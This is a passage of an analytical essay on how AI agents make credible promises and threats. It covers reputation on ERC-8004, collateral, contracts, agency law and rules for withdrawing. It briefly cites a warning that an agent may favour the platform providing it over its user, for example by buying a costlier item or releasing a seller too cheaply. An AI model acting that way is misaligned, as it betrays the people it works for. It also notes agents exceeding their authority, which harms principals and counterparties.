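Ratings in real use can also be worthless. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, the public identity standard for AI agents, on three blockchains up to May 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered. Faking or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. On the three blockchains, 59%, 74% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fakes. Without their reviews, between 16% and 87% of the rated agents had no valid feedback left.

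**Outside enforcement** needs someone with the power to act and enough information to decide. Leskelä imagines a far more capable AI that checks whether others intend to keep their promises, but doubts that the resulting deals would always be valuable enough to justify using it. Ordinary companies can use courts and arbitrators. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming the arbitrator, the standard of evidence and the cancellation period in advance, but warns that such remedies work only at human speed. Outside enforcement also works much better for promises than for threats. As Leskelä observes, a kidnapper can't realistically hire a lawyer to write a contract obliging him to kill his hostages. Similarly, a contract can give a seller the right to suspend customers who pay late, but no customer will sue to make the seller use it.

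With **posted collateral**, no one has to collect money from an agent that has disappeared. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that agents put a deposit in escrow before taking on high-consequence tasks, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. In the example of the agent handling 100, suppose tying up a deposit costs the agent 5% of the amount. A deposit of about 37 would remove the immediate gain from cheating, but it would cost an honest agent about 1.8 of its fee of 10. Gatta and colleagues warn that, because of such costs, deposits can discourage good service as well as bad conduct. A deposit also needs a judge whom neither side can bribe or fool. If the deposit backs a threat, someone also has to report the agent for being lenient, and the customer who benefited won't do it.

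**Readable code** would let the other side check what an agent will do before relying on it. This works better for a short billing program than for a large language model. Leskelä points out that nobody could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. He thinks advanced AI systems might be similarly opaque, though they might also redesign themselves to be easier to read. Even a fully readable agent might already have arranged something elsewhere that lets it escape its commitment. A buyer who reads the seller's code also has to know that the seller is running it.

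**Contracts that execute themselves** are programs that move money or change access when set conditions hold, usually on a blockchain that neither side controls. The conditions must be ones a program can check. It can easily confirm that a payment arrived, but it has to rely on someone's report about whether the goods were any good. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues argue that existing commitment mechanisms have problems with privacy and integrity, and that users or intermediaries can manipulate them. They favour cryptographic devices, which studies have found able to coordinate trading programs even when opponents stand to make a lot of money by disrupting them. They also use examples from blockchain markets to show security problems that cooperating AI systems could face. Leskelä thinks simple automatic devices suit destructive threats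 better than complicated trade agreements, which is uncomfortable because designers should be most reluctant to automate threats.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods by having six language models play four games in which each player gains by letting the others down. Without any of the methods, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Reputation raised this to between 23% and 32%, and repeated play with the same partner raised it to 59%. Letting a third party choose for the players, according to a published plan, raised it to 70%, and contracts raised it to 80%.

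In these contracts, the players agreed to pay each other amounts that depended on what each did. In the prisoner's dilemma that the models played, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the defector gets 3. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

But Tewolde and colleagues assumed that everyone would pay what the contract required, so the 80% doesn't account for the difficulty of enforcing the contract. Weaker models also account for much of the gap. In a simulation where the more successful models gradually replaced the others, repeated play, third parties and contracts all reached at least 99%. That comparison did not include reputation.

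### Five rules compared

The table applies five rules to the supply promise and the suspension threat. The numbers show what the seller gets. The last column covers a false report of late payment, such as one caused by a bank error. For the rule with announced limits, suppose the seller has told buyers that it may withdraw if its costs exceed 15, and told customers that it will suspend them only after a week's notice, during which they can prove they paid.

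| Rule | Supply at a cost of 13 | Supply at a cost of 18 | Customer is late | False report of lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow through | Delivers, −3 | Delivers, −8 | Suspends, 3 | Suspends, 3 or far less |
| Follow through while it pays | Walks away, 0 | Walks away, 0 | Tolerates, 6 | Leaves service on, 10 |
| Keep or compensate | Delivers, −3 | Pays the buyer, −5 | Tolerates, 6 | Leaves service on, 10 |
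| Keep promises and make no threats | Delivers, −3 | Delivers, −8 | Tolerates, 6 | Leaves service on, 10 |
| Follow through within announced limits | Delivers, −3 | Withdraws, 0 | Suspends after notice, 3 | Accepts proof, 10 |

The figures for "follow through while it pays" assume that the seller faces no penalty and has no reputation to lose. If the seller has enough future customers to impress, the same rule makes it deliver at 13 and suspend late payers. It may also suspend the customer who paid, because other customers will see only that it was strict.

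Walking away looks best for the seller in the two supply columns only because the table starts after the buyer has placed the order. Paying compensation for not delivering, as in efficient breach, avoids the wasteful refusal to deliver when delivery costs 13. When delivery costs 18, an agent that keeps every promise can still lose less than 8 if the buyer agrees to release it for a payment.

Three of the rules remove the suspension threat in practice, because customers learn that the agent won't carry it out. The notice period probably weakens the threat too. If it cuts the share of customers who pay on time from nine in ten to eight in ten, the seller averages 8.6 per customer instead of 9.3. One wrongful suspension per 1,000 customers would cancel the stricter rule's advantage if it cost the seller about 700. The week's notice seems clearly worth having for a seller whose customers include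 hospitals or payroll companies.

The other side has to be able to check whether an announced limit has been reached, but only the seller knows its true costs. If its costs were 13, it could save 3 by claiming they had reached 16. A limit tied to a published price, such as the market price of the main raw material, would be harder to abuse. The designer also has to think of the exceptions in advance, and will miss some.

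### Who may commit, and who may release

An agent's promise is worth little to a buyer if the seller can disown it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two ways an agent can bind its principal. The agent has actual authority if the principal gave it permission, expressly or by implication. It has ostensible authority, which American lawyers call apparent authority, if the principal's words or conduct led the other party reasonably to believe it had permission. Principals who want to escape a deal usually argue that the agent was never their agent or that it exceeded its authority.

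Suppose the seller tells its agent never to sell below 12, and the agent promises to supply at 10. If the seller's website says that the agent can confirm orders, the buyer has a good argument for holding the seller to 10. A secret instruction doesn't help the seller much, because the buyer couldn't have known about it.

A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to cover the loss. In Riedl and Desai's example, someone authorised to spend up to $100 on a delivery spends $150, and owes the principal the other $50. An agent also implicitly guarantees to the other party that they have authority. If they don't, and the principal isn't bound, the other party can sue the agent for the loss. A software agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so a buyer who lost money because the agent had no authority to sell might have no one to recover it from. This is a strong reason to make the principal,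 or whoever supplies the agent, liable for the agent's promises.

Clear instructions help, but they always leave gaps. For example, it may be unclear whether an agent with permission to sell at 10 may also hold that price for six months. Kolt explains that the law expects human agents to make reasonable inferences about what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask. They must also tell the principal about facts it would want to know. By the same standard, a supplier's agent should report a rise in costs to 18 before deciding what to do.

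An agent that asked for approval every time would lose most of its benefit, so the principal needs a threshold for when it must ask. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends explicit approval before an agent makes irreversible or high-value commitments. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes giving less trusted agents spending caps and mandatory oversight, and relaxing these as their record improves. A cap also limits how much the principal can lose on a promise. If the agent may accept no more than 50 orders at a fixed price of 10, and the cost of filling each order rises to 18, the seller loses at most 400.

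The seller can usually withdraw its threat, but only the buyer can release the seller from the supply promise. The seller can still tell its agent not to deliver, and agents must generally follow lawful instructions, but the seller then owes the buyer compensation for the breach.

If the buyer also uses an AI agent, the seller should check that this agent has authority to give up the buyer's claim, since permission to place orders doesn't obviously include it. The seller's agent should verify an unexpected message releasing it from a promise, as a bank would verify an unexpected request to change an account number. The buyer also has reason to be careful. Riedl and Desai warn that an agent may favour the platform that provides it over the user it works for. For example, it might choose a $450 item over the same item at $425 because the platform has a deal with the more expensive seller. Such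 an agent might also release a seller from a commitment for too little compensation.

### A disclosed right to withdraw

The other party needs to know whom the agent represents, so it can judge whether that person or company can pay or deliver. Riedl and Desai note that a human agent who hides the principal can become personally responsible for the deal, and suggest that courts might hold AI developers liable for similar concealment. The other party also needs to know how far the agent can commit its principal and when it may back out.

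A promise is worth less to a buyer who is told that the seller may withdraw. Suppose costs have a one-in-ten chance of rising to 18, and the seller reserves the right to withdraw if they do. To compete with a reliable supplier, the seller has to cut its price from 10 to about 9.44, the same price as a supplier that buyers expect to walk away. Its profit then averages 3.1, which is still more than the 2.8 it would average by charging 10 and always delivering.

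If the seller hides the right and charges 10, it averages 3.6 until buyers find out. The extra 0.5 is exactly what each buyer loses on average by paying for a firmer promise than they got. The seller that discloses the right may withdraw just as often, but its buyers have agreed to the risk and paid less because of it. (This requires the buyer, or the buyer's agent, to have noticed the clause. A sentence on page 40 of the terms may not be enough.)

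Threats can also often deter people despite generous exceptions. The customer who gains 1 by paying late and loses 8 if suspended will pay on time if the chance of suspension is above one in eight. The seller could therefore announce that it will excuse bank failures, medical emergencies and first offences, and still deter most customers who can't count on qualifying. If it reserved the right to excuse anyone for any reason, the announcement would still be honest, but customers would have little reason to expect a suspension.
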